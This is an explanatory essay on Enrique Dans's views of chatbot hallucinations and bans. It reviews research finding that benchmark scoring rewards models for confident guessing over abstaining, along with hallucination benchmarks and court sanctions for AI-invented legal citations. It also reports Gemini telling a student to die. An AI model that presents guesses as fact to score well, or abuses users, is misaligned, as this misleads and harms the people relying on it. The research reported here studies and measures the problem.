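# Enrique Dans on AI hallucinations, reliability and the responsible use of chatbots

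## Who Enrique Dans is and why he opposes bans

Enrique Dans (born 1965) is a Spanish academic who teaches innovation at IE University in Madrid, whose business school he joined in 1990. He has a doctorate in management from the University of California, Los Angeles, and his dissertation dealt partly with how newspapers moved from paper to screen. According to his CV, Dans has published on his blog every day since February 2003. English versions appear on Medium. He also writes a weekly column for the Spanish online newspaper El Español, on whose board he sat from 2015 to 2020. Most of his writing on chatbots is in the blog and the column, often in reaction to that week's news.

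### Chatbots and what they invent

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When a model receives the words "The capital of France is", it uses patterns from the text it learned from (its training data) to compute which words most probably come next, and adds "Paris". It handles harder requests the same way. If a passenger asks for a court decision about luggage lost on a night train, the model may supply the names of the parties, a court and a date even if no such decision exists, because answers to such questions usually look like that. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Dans (2023) gives a similar account in *Geoffrey Hinton y los peligros de la tecnología* ("Geoffrey Hinton and the dangers of technology"), in which the model recombines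 what it finds on a topic and sometimes predicts relations that are not there.

Dans holds that chatbots make these errors, that people should use the tools anyway, and that whoever uses the output must check it against a source that does not depend on the chatbot. In the same 2023 post, he dismissed the idea that the tools might be infallible. The title of his November 2025 post on professional use puts the last claim bluntly: if your artificial intelligence makes things up, that is not my problem.

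The second claim leads Dans to oppose bans. He accepts that chatbots invent facts but still wants them in schools and offices, so he has to answer people who would rather keep them out. He has given several answers over the years, some much better than others.

### "Technologies cannot be uninvented"

Dans's best-known argument against bans dates from May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make chatbots possible, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. About a month earlier, a group of researchers had published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems. Dans thought many people were using both events as a pretext to demonise machine learning. He argued that nobody can uninvent a technology, and that trying to prevent its use is useless because anyone who sees an advantage in applying it to a task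 will do so. He accepted that AI can be regulated, like everything else, but said regulators must first understand it as a whole, including its possibilities as well as its risks.

His example was Google, which had a language model called LaMDA but declined to launch products based on it because it thought the technology needed tighter control. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, by his account without giving much thought to its errors, so Google's caution had only let a competitor go first. This is decent evidence that voluntary restraint fails. It is weaker evidence that restraint in general fails, because Google held back until a competitor arrived that was not bound by any rule, which is a standard argument for having one.

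He had already applied this reasoning to a real ban. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, announced a temporary block on ChatGPT after a data breach, to last "until ChatGPT respects privacy", as the Associated Press (2023) reported. Dans (2023), in *La compleja regulación de la tecnología* ("The complex regulation of technology"), responded on 12 April. Moratoria are impossible, he wrote, because people would not comply with them and whoever ignored them would gain an advantage. Politicians regulate "by ear", and they notice the dangers of a technology sooner than the dangers of adopting it slowly, so they lean towards restriction. The price is competitiveness. A generation of Italians would grow up without easy access to these tools and would lose ground at work to people from countries without the restriction. Companies barred from using them would eventually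 disappear. (The same column calls it absurd to expect technology to regulate itself, so this was never a plea for no rules at all.)

That forecast was never tested. The regulator had set out its terms the day before the column appeared. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required, among other things, a tool for users to object to their data being used for training, and an age gate to turn away self-declared minors. ChatGPT reopened in Italy on 28 April with changes of this kind, according to the Italian site valoroso.it (2023). The block lasted about four weeks and served to put pressure on a company rather than to cut a country off from a technology.

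The ban still raised fair questions. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio singled out its effectiveness, its proportionality and the lack of coordination within Europe. These questions concern the details of one measure, and the inevitability of technology doesn't answer them.

### "Our problem is ourselves"

By October 2024 Dans was also arguing that AI products are still in development and that developers need feedback from ordinary users to improve them. *Inteligencia artificial y actitudes* ("Artificial intelligence and attitudes") (Dans, 2024) describes ways people talk themselves out of taking AI seriously. Some provoke hallucinations and post them on social networks, which he finds funny and possibly even necessary, but of little practical use, above all when people conclude from a handful of errors that the system will always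 perform badly.

Others call the models "stochastic parrots", machines that only remix existing text. Dans replies that algorithms do think, though by different mechanisms from ours and without motivation of their own. He had a lower opinion of the models eighteen months earlier, in April 2023, when he wrote that predicting words has little to do with intelligence. He also dismisses some people's belief that the market will always value human work more highly.

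The last group wants to stop everything because they fear the end of humanity. Dans calls a halt unthinkable. He argues that machines will not threaten human survival because they lack intentions and will continue to lack them for a long time. He worries instead that people less intelligent than the algorithms will use them for ugly ends, and concludes that the problem is ourselves rather than the technology.

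Dans has a point about the mocking of errors, since a collection of amusing failures does not show how often a system fails. His closing argument, that "our problem is ourselves", counts against abolishing AI but not against restricting its use. If anything, it supports restrictions, because if the harm comes from what people do with a tool, the obvious remedy is rules about what they may do with it. States license drivers for much the same reason, and few people regard that as opposition to cars.

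It is also hard to reconcile with the views of Hinton, whom Dans had cited in 2023 as someone who thought the problem lay in how the technology is used. That reading was selective, because Hinton was worried about the systems as well as their users. Fortune (2023) quoted him as expecting the machines to become "much more intelligent than us in the future", and then asking how humanity would survive that. In the 2024 column, Dans agrees that machines will surpass us, since he expects the most intelligent thing on the planet to be an algorithm. He disagrees with Hinton only about whether something without motives can be a threat, and he asserts his answer there more than he argues for it.

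### Newsrooms and classrooms

In February 2025, The New York Times announced that it was adopting AI tools for jobs such as suggesting edits, proposing headlines and preparing interview questions. Dans (2025) defended the decision in *La inteligencia artificial y las reacciones absurdas que genera* ("Artificial intelligence and the absurd reactions it generates"), drawing on his own working habits. He had been writing at least one article a day for twenty-two years. He first used generative AI to illustrate his articles, then to catch typing and grammar mistakes, and later to gather material and think up objections to his own views. He writes the articles himself because he enjoys writing and would not trust AI's version, since visible errors would damage the record on which an academic's credibility depends.

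He then lists four things to consider before handing over a task: its complexity, its frequency, the dependencies between its steps and the consequences of failure. Writing an article is complex because it goes back and forth between stages many times, and people still managed that better than the models of early 2025. Algorithms do best at tasks that recur often and bring plenty of feedback. Dependencies matter because a poor choice of sources at the start produces a poor article at the end, and a model does not go back over its first search unless someone asks. Complexity becomes less of a concern with every new model, but the consequences of failure remain just as important.

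This is the most useful passage in his writing against bans because it explains when not to use the tool. Its weakness is that it relies on each user to apply it. Dans says the same tools would give dreadful results at the kind of publication that feeds Taboola and Outbrain, companies that place promoted links beneath news stories, and that such publications have been using these tools for some time. He concludes that everything depends on the user's criteria and discipline. His example also shows that the least disciplined publishers will ignore his advice, since they have little reason to ask his questions.

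Dans has argued against bans in schools for years, beginning with mobile phones. When a poll found that 85% of Spaniards favoured banning them in schools, Dans (2024), in *Móviles, colegios… y la atrevida ignorancia* ("Phones, schools… and the boldness of ignorance"), told them they were profoundly wrong. He acknowledged addiction, disinformation and bullying, and harshly attacked the companies behind the apps. But he argued that people will use these devices all their lives, so schools should put chargers on every desk and teach pupils to look things up in several places and compare. Dans (2024), in *La inteligencia artificial y la educación personalizada* ("Artificial intelligence and personalised education"), extended the argument to generative AI. He blamed fake news on the refusal to teach people how to use technology, and imagined an AI tutor for every pupil, subject to proper controls.

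Dans made his most careful case against bans in January 2025. In *Inteligencia artificial y educación*, Dans (2025) describes a war of attrition since the launch of ChatGPT between students who use it for everything and institutions that threaten penalties up to expulsion. He cites research that links frequent use of AI without guidance to lower scores in critical thinking, especially among the young, who hand over mental work they would otherwise do themselves. He takes this as a reason to train people rather than restrict the tools, since trained users are more likely to treat an answer as one source among others and to verify it. He calls a ban a blunt instrument that people generally use badly, and argues for more artificial intelligence, used sensibly.

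Yet in the same column he rejects both extremes. He writes that it makes no sense to let pupils use all kinds of generative tools from the earliest years, just as it makes no sense to give them a calculator before they have some fluency in basic arithmetic. This limits a particular use by particular people, but a primary school can hardly enforce it without something very like a ban.

His evidence that prohibition backfires is also thin. He says schools produced the most misinformed and least critical generations by keeping the internet out, but he doesn't compare schools that taught it with schools that didn't. He also has a professional stake in the question, which doesn't make his argument wrong but is worth knowing. *Enrique Dans, experto en innovación educativa* (2025), an interview in the magazine ¡HOLA!, introduces him as director of innovation at TuringDream, a company that applies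 AI to education.

### The limits he accepts

In the ¡HOLA! interview, Dans rejects outright the use of AI detectors to punish students, calling it "irresponsible, almost criminal" because no detector is reliable. Early in 2026 the Spanish government announced that it would bar children under 16 from social networks. When Durán (2026) raised the plan with him in *Enrique Dans*, an interview for Business Insider España, Dans replied that it fell short and that the networks should be off limits to everyone. He argued that most of them break the law and violate privacy because they make their money from finely targeted advertising, which depends on constant spying. He denied that his proposal was paternalistic, saying it would enforce the law and clear the way for new, more European networks.

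In May 2025, Dans called a Texas bill to keep minors off social networks a folly that multiplies the risks. He also welcomed France's ban on unsolicited telemarketing calls in August 2026 as a fundamental step towards ending a nightmare. He dislikes rules that keep people away from a tool because they might use it badly, but supports rules that stop companies from behaving unlawfully or abusively. In *Los errores de ChatGPT ya no son una anécdota* ("ChatGPT's errors are no longer an anecdote"), from June 2026, Dans (2026) treated errors that reach hundreds of millions of users as a problem of responsibility.

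That principle is respectable, and a better one than inevitability, but it undercuts what he wrote about Italy. The Garante acted over the handling of personal data, and he would now close Facebook to everyone on similar grounds. If social networks can be banned, so can a technology in which many millions of people plainly see an advantage.

The telemarketing case is the simplest example of the limits of the argument from inevitability. Nobody can uninvent the telephone, but France has still forbidden one use of it. If a technology is here to stay, trying to abolish it will fail, but whether to allow a particular use depends on other things, such as whether anyone can enforce the rule, how much harm it prevents, and who gains when others break it. Dans's point about competitiveness concerns who gains. It has some force for companies and countries that are competing, but very little for arithmetic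 lessons, because no foreign rival profits if a seven-year-old does sums by hand. Speed limits also show that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it.

Dans's argument against bans is strongest when applied to a general halt to AI development, and his position on a halt has shifted. In the title of a June 2026 post, he called a pause a good idea that will never happen. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was considering a pause if the other laboratories joined in. Dans (2026), in *El dilema del prisionero que puede acabar con la humanidad* ("The prisoner's dilemma that may end humanity"), judged such an agreement practically impossible to reach, define or police. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Dans (2026) took the moral of *La única jugada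 ganadora* ("The only winning move") from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which the only way to win is not to play.

Another September post, *El momento en que Hinton empezó a tener razón* ("The moment Hinton began to be right"; Dans, 2026), opens with a researcher's resignation and his warning that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself. It then turns to two Anthropic employees who put the chance of AI ending humanity within ten years at 10%. Two years earlier, Dans had dismissed both the danger and the idea of a halt. He now takes the danger seriously, and his remaining objection to a halt is the one he raised against moratoria in April 2023, that whoever ignored it would come out ahead.

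## Why chatbots invent things, according to Dans and to research

Dans gives two main explanations for hallucinations: developers train their models on rubbish, and they build them to produce an answer even when the models have no basis for one. Cleaner training data would address only the first problem.

### Rubbish in, rubbish out

In November 2024 a university student who was using Gemini for an assignment on older people's incomes received a message calling him a burden on society and asking him to die. In *Algoritmos y basura* ("Algorithms and rubbish"), Dans (2024) blamed Google's training data rather than a ghost in the machine that hates humanity. As a search company, Google holds a copy of the whole web, and by his account it makes sites accept the use of their content for training if they want to appear in its index. He argues that this collection, which ought to be an advantage,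 also gives Google the most rubbish, because the web has filled up with falsehoods, conspiracy theories and insults.

Dans cites Gemini's recommendations to put glue on pizza, eat stones and cook spaghetti with petrol, and its claim that Barack Obama was the first Muslim president of the United States. He attributes these errors to satirical and humorous pages in the training data, quoting the developers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". He expects more such errors to get through at Google than at other companies, whatever filters it adds later.

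This explains some errors well. If somebody once joked online about glue on pizza, a model can repeat the joke as advice. It doesn't explain the invented court decision about luggage on a night train, which didn't come from satire. The message to the student isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, because it was abuse and not a false answer to his question. Dans also ranks Gemini as the worst chatbot based on errors that went viral, only a month after he criticised people for judging AI by a handful of shared failures.

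### Built to answer

Dans added the second explanation a year later, in a November 2025 essay on lawyers who filed invented precedents, which The Good Men Project republished in English. Hallucinations, he writes, "are not accidents". He still blames poor training data, which he now attributes to developers not wanting to pay for human supervision and fearing accusations of bias if they remove material. But he also blames a design that "systematically prefers to produce something", to give an illusion of wisdom, when the model could refrain from answering. Knowing this, he argues, users have no excuse for not checking.

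On this account, the errors come from choices that companies could make differently. At other times, Dans has been less sure that anyone could prevent the errors. In the title of a September 2025 post, he asked whether hallucinations are "simply inevitable errors". He opened the post by calling "hallucination" a powerful metaphor because it evokes very human images.

By February 2026, Dans had a firmer view. In *Understanding the core architectural flaw in AI system*, he compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall and take them for the world. The models have only text, which is people's incomplete and often distorted account of reality, and they learn to produce plausible language without understanding causes, physical limits or consequences. He writes that more text will not turn fluency into understanding, so hallucinations are "a structural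 limitation" that no patch can fix. He puts his hopes in world models, which learn from sensor readings, simulations and the results of actions, with a language model as the interface.

These explanations are hard to reconcile, because more care should reduce hallucinations if they come from a lack of care, but will help much less if they come from the architecture.

### Errors from clean data

The best test of these explanations is a mathematical argument published in the same month as Dans's post on inevitable errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They argue that even if every statement in the training text were true, a model trained on it would still produce false ones. This applies at least to a base model, which has finished the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but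 not the later stage that turns it into a chatbot.

The proof compares writing true statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Anything above a certain threshold counts as "valid" and the rest as "error". Writing is harder than taking the quiz, since whoever writes a true statement must in effect have rejected all the false candidates. Kalai and colleagues express the link as an inequality:

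share of false statements ≥ 2 × share of quiz items misjudged − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output is above the threshold and how often the training text is. The first stage of training pushes this difference towards zero because it rewards the model for matching the text. When both terms are small, a model that often fails to tell true statements from false ones must also produce false ones, at roughly twice its error rate on the quiz.

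Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help a model with one that its training text never gives. If it guesses, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

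They can also estimate how common such errors should be, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's log are the only one of their species in it. Then roughly a fifth of the birds the birdwatcher sees next will probably be of species not yet in the log. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Countries' capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get those wrong.

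The method works less well for made-up references, the kind of error that gets lawyers into trouble. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that most publications are mentioned in many places, such as CVs and other people's reference lists. Counting single mentions would therefore predict few errors in references, yet references are a prominent source of errors. The researchers suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

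They explain errors in counting letters in a similar way. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because models process text in chunks and not letter by letter. This comes closest to the structural limitation Dans describes, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. So a better model can overcome at least some structural limits.

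### Why guessing pays

The second stage of training is meant to remove the base model's errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, it does reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the sort of rubbish Dans complained about. Confident guesses are harder to remove, and the researchers blame the tests developers use to compare their models.

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a date right. Guessing earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing would still score better on average if the chance were only 1%.

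If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, while abstaining still scores 0. Under this rule, guessing is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure. Some school exams have long penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing.

Of the ten influential tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so they can end up favoring a model that guesses over one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues found an example in OpenAI's own models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer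 errors.

They then ran an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors this way, but they also gave fewer right answers, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Anyone who ranks models by accuracy would therefore reject the method. But when a wrong answer lost a point, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

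The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, though not nearly often enough. With a 3-point penalty and no precaution, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. Better scoring would help, but the models also overestimate how likely their answers are to be correct.

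### Where this leaves Dans's explanations

Dans's second explanation, that chatbots are designed to produce something rather than not answer, is a fair plain-language description of what Kalai and colleagues found. He goes beyond the evidence when he says companies do this to create an illusion of wisdom, since Kalai and colleagues treat the result as unintended. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in that reading, and developers do choose which scores to pursue. The charge of carelessness has become fairer with time, because developers who still rank models by accuracy alone can no longer claim not to know about the effect.

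His first explanation, bad data, has weaker support. The paper lists bad data among the causes of errors, but a base model trained on error-free text would still invent birthdays.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's own summary of the research, says hallucinations are not inevitable. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can abstain when it is uncertain instead of giving a false answer. The paper's example is a system that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would pay for it. The practical problem is how many useful answers people would give up to avoid false ones.

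The argument from Plato's cave is the weakest, because the proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction and applies to any model that developers fit to the same body of language. A machine might well learn from sensors and simulations that petrol doesn't belong in spaghetti, but it wouldn't learn a stranger's birthday or what a court decided in 1987.

### How often current models do it

Language models differ widely in how often they hallucinate. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, tested 57 models on 200 made-up species of microbe and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". The models classified the imaginary species anyway in 33.6% of cases. The highest rate was 92%, for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The lowest was 0.5%, for gpt-5-nano, a small model, so a model evidently doesn't have to be large to answer "NA" when it should.

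The rate also depends heavily on the test. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes medical questions that omitted the correct answer but offered "insufficient information" as an option. The best model, GPT-4o, chose that option only 38% of the time. GPT-5 had recognised 97.5% of the fake microbes as unknown, but here it had the highest hallucination rate, 81%. AI systems now prove major theorems, with a computer checking the proofs, so reliability depends on the task and on whether such a check exists.

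The newest broad measurements come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that an AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people review them. They cite Kalai and colleagues on the reward for guessing, so their main score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining.

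Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) drops the questions that had become too easy. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it failed to answer correctly. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

The most accurate model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its main score, right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, was 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per hundred. So when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about two times in three. The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer instead of 1, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 44, so which model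 is more reliable depends on how much an error would harm the person asking.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2024 column. Google still has the web to train on, rubbish included, yet its models now have the two lowest rates. Google may have become better at filtering its data, but if so, having the most rubbish was never the decisive handicap Dans thought it was.

The test measures what models can recall without a search engine. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, as one would expect when the model can find a page containing the missing fact. When the search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards guessing, and search does not help a model that miscounts letters. Search can also introduce bad information, because a chatbot that finds a satirical page can repeat it as fact, however carefully the developer chose the training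 data.

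## The duty to check, and the lawyers who did not

In November 2025, Dans read a New York Times report about lawyers who expose AI errors in other lawyers' filings, and he responded with the essay that The Good Men Project republished. He concluded from these cases that using AI in sensitive work is "perfectly acceptable under supervision", as long as users spend some of the time they save checking the results. He compares blaming the model for a false citation to telling a teacher that "the dog ate my homework".

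Dans argues that technology is never an excuse, because anyone who uses a tool that can invent data must assume it is fallible and check. He holds the professional responsible and considers relying on false quotations negligence rather than a mitigating circumstance. He also argues that professionals must be taught not only what AI can do but also how it fails, how to detect and correct the failures, and how to tell a client or an institution that they have used it.

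Dans concedes that it may seem wrong to hold the user, rather than the manufacturer, responsible for a product's malfunction. He answers that users have had ample warning, so anyone who chooses not to check is responsible for the consequences.

He applies the same rule in his classes at IE University. Students may use generative models if they share the sequence of prompts, submit their own review of the result and take responsibility for it. A student who cites sources that don't exist gets a lower grade and perhaps a formal warning. He similarly urged teachers in ¡HOLA! to stop hunting for cheats and assess the quality of students' thinking. He distrusts AI detectors, so he asks to see the work behind the answer. The review is the best part of the arrangement because it lets a teacher mark the student's checking, although a student could ask the chatbot to write the review too.

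### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case of invented precedents, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hurt his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply because their firm's subscription gave them little access to federal precedents. They cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, with invented quotations. The decisions had plausible names for a dispute about an injured passenger, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Estate of Durden v. KLM Royal Dutch Airlines*.

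Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court, which ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. A search in a court database would have shown that the cases did not exist, and Mata's lawyers could then have withdrawn the citations. Instead, they stood by the citations and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had tried to confirm that *Varghese* was a real case by asking ChatGPT, the source of the error, and it had answered yes.

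On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in a lawyer's use of a reliable AI tool, but existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and Hicks (2026) says in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeals courts now quote this line to lawyers.

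*Mata* only partly supports Dans. Dans considers filing unchecked material the whole offence, but Castel based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements after the doubts arose. They might have escaped the fine if they had checked and apologised in time.

The programmer Simon Willison expected at the time that such an embarrassing story would keep other professionals from making the same mistake. He called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

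### From 149 cases to 2,334

Charlotin teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started his database in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. It includes cases where a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material and, with a few exceptions, leaves out mere accusations. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December. By 17 May 2026 there were 1,455. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest count as 2,334.

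The number of new cases per quarter seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth with more than five weeks left. But cases reach him late. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each case, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, yet he had found only 690 by mid-December 2025. He found the other roughly 250 in the last two weeks of that year or later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too, though perhaps not enough to reverse the decline.

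Charlotin told Robert that he mainly credits better models and tools, and that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He has a point about the number of cases, since courts receive vast numbers of filings and the database has no figure for those that used AI without trouble. But his explanation is a little awkward for Dans, because it would mean that developers have reduced the number of invented precedents more than users have by checking.

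The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed, in a passage quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Lawyers also need to check the output of specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those figures are now old for such software, but firms bought these tools partly for their reliability.

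### What the courts expect

Courts in several countries now apply something close to Dans's first two points. In January 2026, a New York appellate court sanctioned a lawyer over invented precedents in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a foreclosure case. The court said lawyers may use generative AI but objected to their relying on it without human oversight. That June, another New York appellate court sanctioned a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, as Mealey's (2026) reported in *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions*. The lawyer had eventually admitted that the false citations in his brief probably came from AI.

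A year before Dans wrote about the "dog ate my homework" excuse, Spain's Constitutional Court rejected a similar one from a lawyer who had filed 19 false quotations of its doctrine and blamed a scrambled database. In the Tribunal Constitucional's *Nota Informativa 90/2024* (2024), the court noted that he had produced no such database. More importantly, it held that the cause, whether AI or something else, made no difference because a lawyer is always responsible for reviewing the entire contents of a filing.

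The high court of Galicia, in north-western Spain, took the same line in 2026. In June its judges accused a lawyer of bad faith over an appeal full of spurious citations, as Pan (2026) reported in *El TSXG investiga a un abogado por usar la inteligencia artificial*. There were 24 of them, and Zamora (2026), in *Spanish lawyer facing possible sanctions after court finds 24 fake AI-generated citations*, describes the mixture: rulings that didn't exist, invented quotations, and real case numbers that belonged to unrelated disputes. In July the court fined him €1,800. It called his conduct a breach of the most elementary professional duties and a lack of respect for the court, according to elDiario.es (2026), in *El Tribunal Superior de Galicia multa a un abogado con 1.800 euros*. The OECD's *Spanish Lawyer Fined for Submitting AI-Generated Legal Document with Fabricated Citations* (2026) adds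 that the judges stressed the need for human verification and that he also faces disciplinary proceedings. (The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, but the number of citations matches Zamora's.)

The fine works out at €75 per false citation, far more than a lawyer in the Canary Islands paid. In February 2026 the high court there fined him €420 for citing 48 false judgments, less than €9 for each, and referred him to his bar association, as La Voz de Lanzarote reported in *Lawyer who cited non-existent sentences made by Artificial Intelligence condemned to pay* (2026). By July the same court had fined another lawyer €840. Its judges said that by then he should have known about AI hallucinations, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Fine to another lawyer in the Canary Islands for citing false jurisprudence*. This is Dans's argument about fair warning, and each case reported in the newspapers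 strengthens it.

Judges distinguish degrees of fault more finely than Dans does. In March 2026 the high court of Navarra closed proceedings against a lawyer who had cited invented case law, because she apologised promptly and had not acted in bad faith, according to Letslaw's *Artificial intelligence and the duty of diligence*. Dans says little about what should happen after an honest mistake. The Navarra approach is practical because a lawyer who expects some leniency for admitting a mistake has less reason to stand by invented cases, as Mata's lawyers did.

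American courts have also held more people responsible for checking. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations, as Bloomberg Government (2026) reported in *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision*. Other courts have faulted lawyers for missing false citations in their opponents' briefs, according to the ABA Journal, which also describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which the trial court missed false citations. Dans puts the duty to check on whoever uses the chatbot, but a false citation in a case also creates work for people who never used one.

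The American Bar Association's guidance, which Dans cites in support, is more flexible than his rule. Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality and communication to generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, but the lawyer must review any output that goes to a court, including citations, and correct the errors.

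### Why checking a few citations is not enough

A made-up example shows why courts insist on this. Suppose a chatbot invents 2% of its citations, and each error is independent of the others. The chance that all 20 citations in a filing are real is then 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that at least one is invented. Checking ten of the 20 and correcting any errors among them still leaves an 18% chance that the filing contains an invented citation.

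In practice the errors cluster, as the Spanish filings with 24 and 48 of them suggest. At the same average rate, fewer filings would contain any invented precedents, but those that did would contain many.

The same arithmetic helps explain why people stop checking. Two filings in three would contain no invented precedent, so a lawyer who never checks will usually get away with it and may conclude that the tool is reliable. Over five such filings, the chance of at least one invented precedent rises to 87%. Better models increase the temptation to skip the checks. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, a lawyer would on average file about 25 briefs before one contained an invention, and each check until then would seem like wasted effort.

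### People without a lawyer

Dans wrote his essay about professionals, but most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves. According to Hicks, licensed lawyers were involved in more than 800 of the more than 2,000 cases. Dans describes users who accept answers without question as lazy and unprofessional. That is fair enough for a lawyer with a paid research subscription, but it poorly describes someone who turned to ChatGPT because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

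The consequences for such people vary. Charlotin lists a litigant in Maine who cited two invented cases and misrepresented other material in June 2023. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay costs and the other side's legal fees. In Western Australia, a man who had cited fictitious authorities in May 2023 lost his appeal but paid no penalty, because he had no lawyer.

Dans could reply that checking whether a case exists no longer takes money or training. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a free website where anyone can paste a citation and see the decision it refers to. Developers can use a companion service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. These tools are a good answer to the problem of invented precedents, at least in the United States and for people who know to check.

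It is a weaker answer to the errors the Fifth Circuit described. As Hicks points out, the lookup can't show whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. Checking that requires careful reading, which is hard without legal training. Finding out whether a later court has overturned the decision generally requires a paid subscription to a commercial service. People without lawyers can therefore confirm fairly easily that a case exists, but may be unable to do the other checks.

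### Whether users check

The largest relevant study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four large online collections. References suit such a test because a cited work either exists or doesn't. The number of invented references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and a conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. They were especially common in fields that took up AI quickly, in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career authors. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

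These authors had every reason to check their references. They put their names to the papers, they knew how references work, and looking one up takes a minute or so. The study doesn't show what share of them checked, because an author who finds an invented reference and deletes it leaves no trace in the published paper. Charlotin's database has the same limitation, so both sources show that many people fail to check, but not how many do check.

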